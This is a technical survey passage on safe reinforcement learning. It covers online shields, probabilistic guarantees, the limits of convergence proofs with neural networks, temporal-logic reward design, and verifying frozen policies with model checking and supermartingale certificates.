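A shield for a large environment may have to cover more states than a computer can analyse in advance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that computes the risk of each action while the agent is acting. For example, a robot driving down a corridor doesn't have to choose its next direction until it reaches the end, so a model checker can use that time to work out the risk of each option over the next few steps.

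The method was tested on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the snakes choose a direction at each crossing. In 200 measurements for each setting, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. An earlier shield for a similar task looked only 10 steps ahead and took about six hours to compute in advance. However, the new method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and nothing ensures that the computation finishes before the agent has to choose, so the method suits tasks where the agent can wait.

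A shield that looks only a few steps ahead can also let the agent reach a state with no safe action. On the icy slope, a shield that looked one step ahead would allow the robot to hold in cell 2, because a single slip from there doesn't reach the pit. But after that slip, every action would be dangerous.

The Snake experiments also tested the effect of removing the shield after training. Könighofer and colleagues trained several neural-network agents and had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without one. Some shields also applied a penalty of −100 for every action they blocked.

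| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Same shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with threshold 0.5 and penalties | 741 | 925 |

An agent trained behind a shield doesn't experience the collisions the shield prevents, so it has little reason to learn to avoid them. The penalties helped, but the agents trained with a shield still did worse than the one trained without it. With the shield on, all four agents won about equally often. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

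### A minimum probability in every episode

Some methods let the engineer set a minimum probability that each training episode will succeed. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) does this for tasks with a deadline, such as collecting a parcel, delivering it and returning to base within 62 steps. The deadline makes it possible to enforce "eventually" requirements as well as "always" requirements. The agent may pursue other rewards as long as it still has a high enough chance of completing the task.

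The method does not need exact transition probabilities. The engineer must know which transitions are possible and which have a probability of at least 1 − ε. From this, the algorithm computes the distance d, the smallest number of such likely moves that would complete the task. It assumes that an unintended move increases d by at most one. If k steps remain and the agent heads straight for completion, it can afford up to m = (k − d)/2 unintended moves, rounded down. Its chance of success is therefore at least

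Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(k−i), summed over i from 0 to m,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k steps. With ε = 0.1 and ten steps left, this is about 0.93 at distance 6, 0.74 at distance 8 and 0.35 at distance 9.

Before training, the algorithm checks every action at every time step of the episode. It removes an action if the worst possible outcome would put the lower bound on the probability of satisfying the specification below the chosen level. When no actions remain, the agent moves directly toward completing the task.

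Aksaray and colleagues state that every episode then succeeds with at least the chosen probability if the bound is high enough at the start. Their proof has a gap. They separately analyze what happens after the agent's last free choice, but whether the agent gets another depends on chance.

Suppose the target is 0.81, ε is 0.1, and the agent starts at distance 2 with four steps left. It has no free choice on the first step, so it moves toward completion. If this step succeeds, the rule allows the agent to step away again for another reward, which lowers its chance of success to 0.81. If the step fails, the agent needs three successful moves in a row, so its chance is 0.729. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.729, or about 0.802, slightly below the target.

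In the experiments, the agents stayed above their targets. A simulated drone had to make deliveries on an eight-by-eight grid while earning rewards for flying over certain cells. With a target of 70%, it completed the delivery in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. A drone trained by ordinary Q-learning, with rewards only for the delivery, completed it in 35.8%, because it had to learn the task first.

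More cautious assumptions raised the success rate but reduced the other rewards. In another test with the same target, the drone succeeded in 83.9% of episodes and collected an average reward of about 194 when ε matched the true error rate of 0.1. With ε set to 0.2, it succeeded in 99.0% of episodes but collected about 131.

A target of 70% permits failure in three out of ten episodes, which may be acceptable for late parcels but not for crashes.

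### Does a shield require what the agent was supposed to learn?

The main objection to shields is that they need a model of the environment, while reinforcement learning is meant for unknown environments. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) object that such models take work to build and test, and that computing shields from them takes time. In their method, the user lists actions that are unsafe or cannot be part of an optimal policy, and the shield blocks those actions. This removes the need for a model, but the user still has to know which actions are dangerous. Their analysis also covers only deterministic environments.

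Alshiekh and colleagues accept that needing a model is the main drawback of shields, but argue that the need is unavoidable. An argument like the one about the twin environments supports this. If one of two actions leads straight to a pit and the agent doesn't know which, then whatever rule it uses for its first choice, it will fall with probability at least ½ in one of the two cases.

Methods that learn about danger during training have the same limit, because they can predict only the dangers that earlier observations or prior knowledge indicate. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) restricts exploration with an adaptive "safe padding" that balances caution against progress toward the goal. The paper guarantees that learning converges and that the resulting policy is optimal, but the padding relies on a local model that the agent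 learns as it goes.

In his doctoral thesis, *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig (2020) notes that guarantees for exploration usually rest on one of two assumptions. One is that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. The other is that it may visit unsafe states during training, which most physical systems could not survive.

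The better reply to the objection is that a shield needs much less information than the agent has to learn. The shield for the water tank uses limits on the flow in and out, but not the relation between the water level and the heater's energy consumption, which the agent has to learn. The shield for the simulated car only needs information about which side has a wall less than 60 pixels away. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent learns from images of the screen, while its shield uses only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board.

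These examples show that a coarse model can be enough when the engineer understands the hazard, even if the rest of the task is unknown. Such a model may still be hard to build. Pranger and Könighofer call constructing faithful models "a formidable challenge", and their software avoids the problem only for its own grid environments.

Another approach is to correct the model during the run. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which a shield starts from an incomplete or incorrect model. The system estimates the probabilities from its observations and periodically computes a new shield. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines shielding with a learned model. However, the shield cannot protect the agent from a danger until the model includes it.

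## Do the guarantees hold when the policy is a neural network?

The convergence theorems in the earlier sections cover agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action in a table. An agent cannot do this if its state includes real numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart, because there are infinitely many states. Designers then usually replace the table with a neural network that computes the estimates from the state, and the theorems no longer apply. Researchers can still prove some things about which policy would earn the most reward, but they need experiments to find out what the network learns.

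### Which steps of the proofs fail

The Q-learning theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. With real-valued states, the agent will probably never return to exactly the same state, so it cannot average repeated observations. The network has to generalise from nearby states, which works only where nearby states behave alike and so fails at the edge of a pit.

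The theorem also needs the updates to shrink the errors. In a table, an update changes only one estimate, but in a network it changes weights that all the estimates share. In their paper on certified learning, Hasanbeig and colleagues warn that adjusting the weights to fit one new sample can worsen the estimates for earlier samples.

A network with a single weight w shows how this can prevent convergence. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself forever, and neither gives a reward, so both correct values are 0. The network's estimate is w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. With γ = 0.99, the Bellman equation gives both states the target 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. A table could store this target for both states, which would reduce the largest error from 2w to 1.98w. But the network cannot give both states the same non-zero value. The least-squares fit to the two targets changes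 the weight to 1.188w, which raises the estimate for state 2 to about 2.38w. After 50 rounds, both estimates are about 5,500 times as large as at the start.

Designers have two common remedies. Experience replay stores past steps and trains the network on random samples of them, and a target network (a slowly changing copy) computes the targets. Both make learning more stable in practice, but neither restores the theorem. (Almanac, an algorithm for several agents, does have a convergence theorem that allows function approximation.)

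Several proofs also rely on the positive gap between the best policy and the next best, which exists because a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. With continuous states or actions, there may be no gap.

Suppose a robot has to drive laps of a track forever. Before starting, it chooses a speed setting x between 0 and 1 that it cannot change later. It gets onto the track with probability ½ + ½√x, and on each lap it crashes with probability x. With x = 0, it satisfies the formula with probability ½. With any higher setting it eventually crashes, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

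Suppose the robot earns a reward for each lap, and each lap multiplies all later rewards by a discount factor η. When x is very small, √x is much larger than x, so the better chance of starting outweighs the risk of a crash. The setting that earns the most is therefore above 0. With η = 0.99, it is about 0.000025. The same holds for every η below 1, so no discount factor makes the robot choose the right setting.

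### What researchers can prove for continuous states

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate have the agent move through the product of the environment and an LDBA. The agent earns a positive reward when the automaton reaches an accepting set it has yet to visit in the current round, and a negative reward when the automaton can no longer accept. They state as a theorem that, for continuous states and actions, the policy that maximizes expected discounted return also maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification.

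In a finite MDP, the proof of such a theorem can use accepting end components. For continuous states, Hasanbeig and colleagues argue directly from the automaton that a run satisfying the formula collects infinitely many positive rewards. They assume that an optimal policy exists and that the designer has tuned the discount factor.

The proof is incomplete. It relies on tuning the discount factor so that a policy more likely to satisfy the formula has a higher return than the policy that is best for the reward. This works for two fixed policies, but changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best for the reward. For the lap robot, at every discount factor, some policy that is certain to crash has a higher return than the more reliable one. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, such as a gap between the best policies and the rest.

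Even then, the guarantee would cover only the best policy for the reward, which the network may never find. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that the training result depends on the number of hidden layers, the activation functions and other design choices, and they do not estimate how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Their paper on certified learning proves convergence for finite MDPs and relies on experiments for continuous ones.

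Their algorithm, modular DDPG, trains actor networks, which choose actions, and critic networks, which estimate the value of those actions. Training moves each actor toward actions with higher estimated values. Each automaton state has its own actor and critic, so the agent switches networks as it progresses toward satisfying the formula. The baseline is ordinary DDPG without the automaton.

| Simulated task | Requirement | Success, ordinary DDPG | Success, modular DDPG |
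|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole 1 | Eventually stay forever in one of two regions | 100% | 100% |
| Cart-pole 2 | Visit both regions infinitely often, never drop the pole or enter the unsafe ends of the track | 0% | 100% |
| Mars rover, Melas Chasma | Reach a low-risk site, then a riskier one, avoiding unsafe ground | 21.4% | 98.8% |
| Mars rover, Victoria crater | Visit 12 checkpoints in order without falling into the crater | 0% | 100% |

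Ordinary DDPG fails the second cart-pole task because it has no record of which region the cart visited last. On the rover tasks, DDPG received a positive reward only after the rover had visited all the targets in order, so the comparison also reflects the automaton's intermediate rewards.

The rover reached all 12 checkpoints in each of 200 test runs, so we can be 95% confident that it does so more than 98.5% of the time. The cart-pole results are harder to interpret because those formulas concern infinite runs. The balancing policy from the first section, which drops the pole once in a million steps on average, would pass all 200 tests of 500 steps each about 90% of the time, although its satisfaction probability is 0. Ruling out such rare failures requires a formal check of the trained network.

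### When the agent almost never sees a reward

If the agent earns a reward only at accepting states, it may have to complete a long task by chance before it can learn anything. LCER, the replay method from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, helps the agent learn more from each step by also storing what would have happened from every other automaton state, as described earlier. A robot that reaches the charger after a fall can still learn what reaching it would have been worth before the fall.

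Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints*, found that replay alone was not enough. In FlatWorld, one of their environments, an agent has to keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region without entering a blue one, and it can earn a separate bonus in purple regions nearby. The agent trained with LCER learned to collect the bonus and ignored the formula.

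Their method, CyclER, also rewards partial progress. It first lists the cycles in the automaton that pass through an accepting state. If a cycle has four transitions, the agent earns ¼ the first time it takes each one, and it can earn these rewards again only after visiting an accepting state. This limit stops the agent from earning rewards forever by repeating part of a cycle. Some cycles may be physically impossible, so after each run CyclER assigns the rewards from whichever cycle gives the highest total. One version also rewards the agent for getting closer to the next region.

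Shah and colleagues measured the average number of visits to accepting states per run:

| Training method | Gridworld | FlatWorld | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER with distances | not tested | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| CyclER | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0 |
| LCER | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| LCER, no bonus reward | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0 |

CyclER clearly helps, but these numbers are low for formulas that require infinitely many visits to an accepting state. In Safety-Gymnasium, where a simulated robot has to press two buttons in turn while avoiding moving obstacles, an average of 0.42 visits per run means at least 58% of runs never reached an accepting state.

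The paper also proves a theorem about combining the two rewards. The agent maximises R + λV, where R is the discounted bonus and V is the discounted reward for accepting visits. The best policy for this sum also has the highest possible V if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest bonus per step, and ε is the gap in V between the policies most likely to satisfy the formula and all others. Shah and colleagues assume that this gap is positive, which fails for the lap robot. They also note that ε is usually unknown, so they chose λ by trial and error, with values from 50 to 300.

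Another response to failed training is to change the formula. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, do this for finite tasks that require reaching some regions while avoiding others. Suppose a robot has to pass through a middle room that contains a trap. Their program, AutoSpec, detects that runs through one part of the room fail and removes that part from the target region. It can also add waypoints or alternative routes.

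Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined formula also satisfies the original. A policy is therefore at least as likely to satisfy the original formula as the refined one. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will learn the refined task. AutoSpec uses sampled runs to test whether a policy is good enough.

### One network for many formulas

Each agent trained with modular DDPG or CyclER learns a single formula and has to be retrained from scratch if that formula changes. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) instead train one network to follow formulas it has not seen. They compare their method, SemLTL, with two earlier ones.

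LTL2Action rewrites the formula after each step so that it describes what remains to be done. Once the agent has seen red, for example, F (*red* ∧ F G *yellow*) becomes F G *yellow*. The agent earns a reward when the formula becomes *true*. This never happens with G F *charger*, so the method cannot handle such formulas.

DeepLTL (2025) builds the whole LDBA and lists sequences of labels to reach and avoid that would keep the automaton returning to accepting states. The policy follows the sequence that a critic network rates most feasible. Listing the sequences can take a long time when the automaton is large.

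SemLTL builds only the automaton states it needs. Each state has one or two formulas describing what remains to be done, and the network receives numbers computed from them. One of these numbers is the change in "trueness", the share of truth assignments that satisfy the formula if we treat its temporal parts as independent propositions. F *red* ∧ F G *yellow* has a trueness of ¼, and F G *yellow* has ½, so reaching *red* counts as progress. Trueness is only a rough guide, since F *red* ∧ G ¬*red* also has a trueness of ¼ even though no run can satisfy it.

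The researchers tested the methods in LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid of letters, and in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot with continuous actions moves among coloured zones. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran 500 test episodes per seed. For finite tasks, they report success rates:

| Environment and tasks | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
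| LetterWorld, small | 9 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, changing hazards | 233 | 0.57 | timeout | 0.99 |
| LetterWorld, one fixed hazard | 1,072 | 0.12 | timeout | 0.91 |
| ZoneEnv, small | 9 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ZoneEnv, changing hazards | 83 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv, one fixed hazard | 1,162 | 0.39 | timeout | 0.79 |

A timeout means the method produced no action within 600 seconds. On the tasks with one fixed hazard, SemLTL built only about seven automaton states per episode. Its main advantage is that it can handle large automata. On small ones, DeepLTL does about as well or slightly better.

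For formulas about infinite runs, Abate and colleagues count visits to accepting states instead. On ZoneEnv tasks that end with staying in a zone forever, SemLTL averaged 2,503 visits and DeepLTL 914. On patrol tasks, the averages were 2.44 and 2.13. The stay-in-a-zone averages are much larger because every step in the final zone counts as a visit, whereas a patrol has to complete a whole round for each visit. The counts do not translate into satisfaction probabilities, because an agent that committed to a zone, stayed for 900 steps and then left would score 900, although the automaton would reject its run.

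Training also uses a reward of 1 per accepting visit and an ordinary discount factor. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that this combination introduces the bias discussed earlier.

### Formulas that return a degree of satisfaction

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued signals, such as distances and speeds, and can set time limits. F_[0,30] *home* means "home within 30 seconds". An STL formula gives each run a number, called its robustness, as well as a verdict of true or false. For "at least 1 metre from the pit", the robustness at any moment is the distance minus 1. "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

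If a robot's closest approach to the pit is 1.4 metres, the run satisfies "always at least 1 metre from the pit" with a robustness of 0.4. The run still satisfies the specification as long as every distance measurement is off by less than 0.4 metres. This guarantee covers only the recorded run, not the policy that produced it.

A policy with higher average robustness can violate the formula more often. Suppose one policy always achieves 0.1, while another achieves 1 in half its runs and −0.2 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.4, but it violates the formula in half its runs, because negative robustness means a violation. Robustness also depends on the whole run, so it cannot serve directly as a reward for an agent that sees only the current state. Adding all past states to the agent's input would solve this, but the input becomes too large for long tasks.

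Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, store less history. Suppose a robot must return to a target area within one second each time it leaves. Their reward machine starts a clock at each departure and stores only the clocks and the automaton's progress. It also treats each condition as true with a probability that grows with the safety margin, so the robot earns more reward for satisfying the formula by a wider margin.

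The reward follows the two-discount scheme from the section on reward parameters, with a reward of r at accepting states and discount factors of 1 − r there and 1 − r² elsewhere. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

This guarantee is very narrow, because the agent reaches a return of 1 only if it earns the full reward at every step. If the task is to reach a distant goal, the automaton spends some time outside its accepting states first, so even a perfect policy has a return below 1. A return close to 1 guarantees nothing, since with r = 0.01, an agent that earned the full reward for 10,000 steps and then always violated the formula would have a return within 10⁻⁴³ of 1 but a satisfaction probability of 0.

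In the experiments, agents controlled simulations of a cart-pole, three robotic arms and a robotic hand with many joints. A position signal had to rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required it to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The baselines used robustness as their reward. For memory, they used either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or a recurrent network.

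On the easier formula, the agents with reward machines quickly reached satisfaction rates of 1 and beat the baselines everywhere except on one robotic arm, where the baselines were competitive. On the harder formula, the baselines did much worse, while the agents with reward machines still reached optimal or nearly optimal rates. The researchers estimated these rates from 100 test episodes of at most 500 steps, so they tested "always" only over that length. They also set both discount factors to 0.99, so the theorem does not cover the program they tested.

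In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write the reward machine by hand and use STL formulas to trigger its transitions. During a run, their program computes lower and upper bounds on the final robustness. For example, if the closest the robot has come to the pit so far is 1.4 metres, the final robustness cannot exceed 0.4. They prove no theorem about the learned policies.

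One of their formulas detects when training is stuck. A cart had to visit a region on the left and then one on the right, but some agents stayed on the left, where they earned a small reward at every step. The researchers therefore ended the episode whenever the cart stayed on the left for 300 consecutive steps, starting anywhere between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs produced an agent that completed the task.

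Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also trained agents to fetch a key and open a door on grids of up to 12 by 12 cells. On the largest grid, agents with the reward machine took 27 steps on average, while agents trained by the same algorithm without it took 926. But they rewarded the baseline only for opening the door, whereas the machine also tracks whether the agent has the key. The improvement may therefore come from the extra guidance and memory, which an ordinary reward machine could also provide.

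All these systems are small. Modular DDPG and both STL methods use networks with two hidden layers of 256 or 400 units. The largest automata, in the SemLTL tests, average a little over 1,000 states. The most complicated body is the simulated hand.

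## Can a policy be verified once training has stopped?

Once a policy is frozen, verifying it means finding how likely it is to satisfy the formula, whether or not learning has converged. If the engineer has a model of the environment, a program can often compute that probability or a bound on it. Without a model, the engineer can still estimate the probability from sampled runs, but with a weaker guarantee.

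### From a frozen policy to a Markov chain

Fixing the policy removes the choice of action from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain, in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. If the policy takes action π(s) in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′). If the policy chooses at random, the chain's transition probabilities are averages over the actions, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each one.

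Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, gives a four-state example. We can call the states start, halfway, goal and empty:

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| start | a | halfway 0.7, goal 0.3 |
| start | b | halfway 0.4, empty 0.6 |
| halfway | a | goal 0.8, empty 0.2 |

The agent can never leave the goal or the empty state. Suppose training stops at a policy that always takes action a. Let x be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from the start, and y the same probability from halfway. Then y = 0.8 and x = 0.3 + 0.7y = 0.86. If the policy took action b at the start instead, x would be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

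In larger chains, states can lead back to each other, so the model checker solves a system of linear equations, one per state. For a general LTL formula, it combines the chain with the automaton, as in the product MDP, and computes the probability of ending up in an accepting region.

The value 0.86 is exact for this policy in this model. It would be the same if ten steps of training had produced the policy, or if a person had written it by hand. But it no longer applies once learning resumes, because a single update that changed the action at the start from a to b would lower the probability to 0.32.

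### What sampled runs can establish

An engineer without a model can run the policy many times and count the failures, but cannot determine from this whether the policy satisfies a formula about infinite runs. Suppose the robot on the icy slope slips with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, and training stops at a policy that holds in cell 2 and moves away from the pit in cell 1. As explained earlier, the robot is certain to fall eventually, so G ¬*pit* has probability 0.

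But starting from cell 2, the robot takes about a million steps on average to fall. If a tester watches 3,000 runs of 100 steps each, there is a 74% chance that none contains a fall, in which case every state in the sample satisfies ¬*pit*. Longer runs would reveal this robot's falls, but a smaller slip probability would hide them again.

Statistical model checking therefore works with formulas that have a deadline. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) uses a bounded version of LTL so that a finite number of steps is enough to decide whether each run succeeds or fails.

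Suppose 3,000 independent runs contain no failure. If the true probability of failing before the deadline were 0.001, this would happen with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.001. This bound is the one-sided form of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Automatic Verification of LLVM Code* (2020) uses to check programs.

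A simpler method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs in advance. To estimate a probability to within δ with confidence 1 − α, the engineer needs

n = ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

runs, rounded up. An error of 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, and an error of 0.001 takes about 1.8 million. The formula has to cover every possible outcome, so it is wasteful when failures are rare. For 3,000 runs it gives an error of about 0.025, even if none of them fails.

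*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) calls a statistical model checking procedure sound if, over many repetitions, at least the stated share of its intervals contain the true probability. Checking the interval after every run and stopping when it looks good can make the procedure unsound, unless the method accounts for repeated checks.

The number of runs does not depend on the size of the environment or the network, but the result holds only up to the time limit used in the tests.

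### Checking a neural policy state by state

If the environment has finitely many states, a checker needs only the action the neural network takes in each one, however many weights the network has. An earlier paper also called *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that builds the Markov chain from these actions. The user describes the environment in the input language of the model checker PRISM. Starting from the initial state, the tool gets an action from the network, adds the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the finished chain to Storm. Users can check a policy at any stage of training, whatever the network's architecture.

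An engineer with a complete model could in principle compute the best policy directly and skip the learning. This becomes too expensive when the MDP is large. On a 10-by-10 grid with two moving obstacles, the MDP has about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain for one trained policy has 29 million, which Storm could handle. The two papers report these results, among others:

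| Task | States in MDP | States in chain | Result for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | Falls into the water with probability 0.18 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Runs out of fuel with probability 0 |
| Maintenance of three bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | A bridge fails within 20 years with probability 0.0355 |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | Expected time to a collision is 546 |
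| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Model checking failed |

A network with four hidden layers of 512 units chooses bridge repairs each year from a budget that refills every four years. The best possible failure probability is 0, and the check found a higher one, so training had not found an optimal policy. Gross also gave the network a false date that always fell in the last four years of the 20-year period, and the failure probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the policy neglects maintenance near the end of the period, when later failures no longer count.

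The tool requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy. A policy that tracks an automaton counts as memoryless if the model includes the automaton's state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds the same kind of chain for stochastic policies.

### Grouping states together

When states are real-valued, a program cannot query the network at every state. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) instead divide the state space into regions. For each region and action, they compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the network chooses that action anywhere in the region. They also compute a region that contains every state the action could lead to from there.

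The result is a finite model with intervals instead of exact probabilities. A model checker finds the highest probability the intervals allow for a failure within k steps, and Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability is never higher. For example, if the network picks a fatal action with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 throughout a region, the checker uses 0.05. When an interval is too wide, the program splits the region and tries again.

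They tested small networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The time limits below are typically the longest they could check within three hours.

| Task | Steps covered | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 to 0.63 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 |

The ranges come from different settings of the method. For the bouncing ball, rectangular regions gave a bound of 0.63, while octagonal ones proved that failure was impossible. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous, because the regions may be too coarse.

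### Supermartingale certificates

Bacci and Parker's method follows the policy step by step, so it slows down as the time limit grows. Runs of any length can be covered by a supermartingale certificate, a function V that assigns a non-negative number to every state, such that the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next until the run succeeds or fails.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The chance of ever holding $10 is at most one in ten, since otherwise the gambler could have more than $1 on average by stopping at $10. In the same way, if V starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 0.1.

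Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use this idea for reach-avoid tasks. They prove that a policy succeeds with probability at least p, where p is below 1, if some continuous function V meets four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 in every state x.
- V(x) ≤ 1 in every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
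- For some ε > 0, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − ε in every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

V is never negative, so it cannot keep falling by ε on average forever. With probability 1, the run therefore reaches either the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). By the gambler's argument, the probability of reaching such a state before the target is at most 1 − p.

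Suppose a robot starts at position 2 in a corridor, with its target at position 0 and a stairwell at position 8. Under the frozen policy, each step takes it one position closer to the target with probability 0.75 and one position further away with probability 0.25. Let V(x) = 2^(x−2). V is 1 at the start and 64 at the stairwell. After a step from x, its expected value is 0.75 × V(x)/2 + 0.25 × 2V(x) = 0.875V(x), so it falls by at least 0.0625 everywhere between the target and the stairwell. The four conditions hold for p = 0.98, where 1/(1 − p) is 50. This proves that the robot succeeds with probability at least 98%. (The true probability is about 99.9%.)

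The conditions involve only single steps, so checking a certificate is much easier than following all possible runs, but finding one is harder. Žikelić and colleagues train a neural network to represent V, but as *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes, a learned certificate guarantees nothing until someone verifies it. Their program therefore checks the expected decrease on a grid of states. At the grid points, it requires a larger decrease than the theorem does, to cover the states in between. The extra margin depends on the grid spacing and on how quickly the policy, the environment and V can change between states. If the check fails, the program adds the states where it failed to the training data and trains again.

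The program usually trains the policy along with the certificate. In a separate experiment, the researchers started from policies that had only a fifth of the usual initial training.

| Task | Certified success, normal initial training | Short training, policy frozen | Short training, policy adjusted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | none found | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | none found | none found |
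| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none found | 80.9% |

Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe, but it leaves the engineer without a guarantee. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that existing deep policies often fail to ensure a high success probability. It trains the policy and certificate together for continuous-time systems. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) covers tasks where such a system must also remain in the target region, and certifies a pendulum with a neural controller.

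### Certificates for omega-regular formulas

A reach-avoid certificate cannot show that a robot keeps returning to its charger. *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) gave the first certificates for all omega-regular formulas. The method combines the system with a deterministic Streett automaton, which has pairs of sets (A, B). The automaton accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits A only finitely often or B infinitely often.

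For each pair, the certificate is a non-negative function V. At each step, the expected value of V must fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 in states that are in A but not in B, may rise by at most a fixed amount M in B, and must not rise anywhere else. Runs that keep visiting A but stop visiting B have probability 0, because V would keep falling in expectation with no rise to offset it, and V cannot go below 0. The conditions need to hold only in a set of states that contains the start and that the system never leaves.

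For G F *charger*, A contains every state and B contains the charger. If the charging robot's policy is to always creep in the yard, we can set V to 0 at the charger and 2 in the yard. Creeping reaches the charger half the time, so the expected value of V falls from 2 to 1. Leaving the charger raises V by 2, which the conditions allow. These two values of V are enough to prove that a robot starting at the charger returns to it infinitely often with probability 1.

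Abate, Giacobbe and Roy's program found certificates for 11 problems in under 30 seconds each. In one, a heating controller had to ensure that a room eventually stayed within 3 degrees of its target temperature forever. Most of these systems have a single real-valued variable and simple piecewise linear behaviour. The method also proves only that a formula holds with probability 1.

Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, extended certificates to probabilities below 1. They use two functions on the product of the system and an LDBA. The first bounds the probability of leaving a safe set of states, and the second proves that runs within this set visit accepting states infinitely often. Suppose the first function starts at or below a negative number η, falls by at least ε per step on average, and changes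 at each step by an amount within a range of width M. The probability that it ever reaches zero is then at most exp(8ηε/M²).

Their main example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and adds a random number between −2 and 1 at each step. If it ever passes 100, it stops forever. The formula is true if the walk drops to 0 or below infinitely often. With x − 100 as the safety function, η is −97, ε is 0.5 and M is 3, so the probability that the walk ever passes 100 is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Their experiments also used random walks, which are far simpler than most systems with neural policies.

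The earlier conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system can satisfy a formula without having such a certificate. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a gambler who bets on fair coin tosses until in debt, and on slightly unfavourable ones while in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. But the expected time until the gambler first falls into debt is infinite, and it would have to be finite if there were a function that fell by ε at every step. The paper gives new conditions for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If such a system satisfies an omega-regular formula with probability 1, a certificate always exists. If the probability is lower, certificates can prove bounds as close to it as desired. The theorem does not show how to find these certificates.

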